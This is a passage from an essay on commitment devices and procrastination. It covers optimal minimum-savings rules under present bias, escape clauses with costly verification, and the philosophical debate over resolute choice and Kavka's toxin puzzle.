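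If she were unbiased, the best rule would leave her completely free, and if θ were certain, it would fix the amount in advance. When she is biased and θ is uncertain, the paper shows that the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving. This is because her later self, with urgency θ, spends as much as an unbiased person with urgency θ/β would. If θ is 1.1, she spends as if it were 1.375, a level of urgency that could really occur. But if θ is above 1.2, she spends as if it were above 1.5, which it never is. No real need could justify spending that much, so there is no benefit in allowing it.

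The best cut-off is lower still. At that point, the average urgency of everyone at or above the cut-off equals the urgency that a person exactly at the cut-off acts on:

(θ + 1.5)/2 = θ/0.8, so θ = 1.

A person with an urgency of 1 would choose to spend £1,000 and save £800. The rule should therefore require her to save at least £800 and otherwise leave her free. The next table shows how much each rule costs her, measured by how much she would have to lose under a perfect plan to be as badly off as she is under the rule.

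| Rule | Cost compared with a perfect plan |
|---|---|
| Save exactly £900 | £20 |
| No rule | £11 |
| Save at least £800 | £6 |

Here a rigid rule is worse than no rule. But if β were 0.5, the best minimum would be £900. She would never want to save more than that, so this minimum would leave her no real freedom.

A minimum alone isn't always the best rule. Amador and colleagues show that it is if and only if levels of need don't become less common too quickly as urgency rises towards the cut-off. When β is 0.8, a 1% rise in urgency can make the level of need at most about 6% less common. The example easily meets this condition because every level is equally common.

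A late deadline for a task is much like a minimum savings requirement. The agent can choose any day until the point where no good reason could explain further delay. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about dividing money, not about when to stop.

In the original paper, Amador and colleagues concluded that, with only two levels of need, the best rule never involves "money burning", a penalty that benefits nobody. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, show that it can. Even with a continuous range of needs, the penalty may fall on people whose needs are greatest. In an earlier version, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), they trace the mistake to an unstated assumption that people withdraw some money in every period, whatever their needs. So a soft deadline with a fine for lateness may sometimes be better than a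 hard one, even if the fine benefits nobody.

If someone else could verify her needs, the rule could depend on them, and she could have the perfect plan. Most rules can't do this. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (2014), Halac and Yared note that a government's spending rules can't specify what to do in every contingency. Partial checks can still help. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared find that when the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything up to the limit, or ask for a check and get whatever the facts justify.

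Universities use a similar rule when they extend a deadline for a student with a doctor's note. For the agent whose task costs 3 now, and who learns the later cost half of the time, the rule would be to do the task now unless she could prove that it would cost only 1 later. Each extension saves 2, so the rule is better than the fixed deadline as long as checking her proof costs less than 2.

### Can an agent simply keep to a plan?

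All these rules are for an agent who will otherwise do whatever seems best at the time. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent needn't choose this way. He defended "resolute choice", which means adopting the plan that is best at the start and then carrying it out because one has adopted it. A resolute employee would write her report on the first Saturday without a contract or a deadline. McClennen supported resolute choice by arguing that resolute agents do better than agents who plan around their later selves, and that they don't have to spend resources on devices that bind them.

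If people can do this, nobody acting alone needs an outside deadline. The person with £1,800 wouldn't need a savings rule either. She could follow the perfect plan because she wouldn't have to prove her needs to anyone, though she would have to be honest with herself about them.

Strotz had already stated the main objection. He wrote that it isn't rational to continue with a plan just because it was once the best available, if it no longer is. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle sharpens the objection. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account before you're due to drink, and you may keep it even if you don't drink. You may not hire somebody to force you or arrange any other outside incentive.

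Most people would accept a day's illness for $1 million. But when the time comes to drink tomorrow afternoon, you will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us. We need a reason to do what we intend. If he is right, an agent can't become resolute merely by noticing that resolute agents do better.

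The philosopher David Gauthier replied that we should judge the act as part of the whole plan. If you drink, you end up with $1 million and a day's illness, which is better than if you had never adopted the plan. He counts this as a reason to drink, and an agent who accepts it can form the intention and collect the money. A critic will answer that by the afternoon you have already adopted the plan, so you can choose only between being ill and being well, with the same amount of money either way.

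I think the critics have the stronger argument, but the toxin puzzle is a poor model of procrastination. The billionaire pays for the intention, and drinking the toxin adds nothing, whereas the employee gains by actually writing her report early. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed asking whether you would later regret having abandoned the plan, and this test separates the two cases. The employee would regret it, because once the Saturdays are over she would rather have missed a film worth 3 than one worth 5. The person who refused the toxin would have no regrets. So we can accept Kavka's conclusion and still think the employee has a good reason to keep to her plan.

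The seller of machines is closer to the toxin case. She benefits from buyers' belief that she won't cut her price, but once they have bought, she gains by cutting it and wouldn't regret doing so. Even if she were resolute enough not to cut it, she would still have to convince her customers of that, so she may need an outside deadline when the employee doesn't.

Meacham shows that an agent who follows standard decision theory gains nothing from willpower alone. She would carry out any plan that agrees with the theory at every step anyway, and she can't carry out any other plan without ceasing to follow the theory. Resoluteness is therefore not just extra willpower added to an ordinary rational agent. A defender of resolute choice has to show that the standard theory gives the wrong advice about single choices, as Meacham's own cohesive decision theory implies.

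Real people seem to be only partly resolute. Strotz believed that most of us start life with inconsistent preferences, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan consistently. In some people the training changes their preferences. Others keep their old preferences and only learn to behave differently, and they have lapses, which Strotz thought explained the splurges and binges most of us know. The students in Bisin and Hyndman's study, who seemed to manage repeated tasks without deadlines, may have relied on the same training. For someone who usually keeps to her plans, a deadline protects her only against the occasional lapse, but every deadline takes away her freedom to respond to news.
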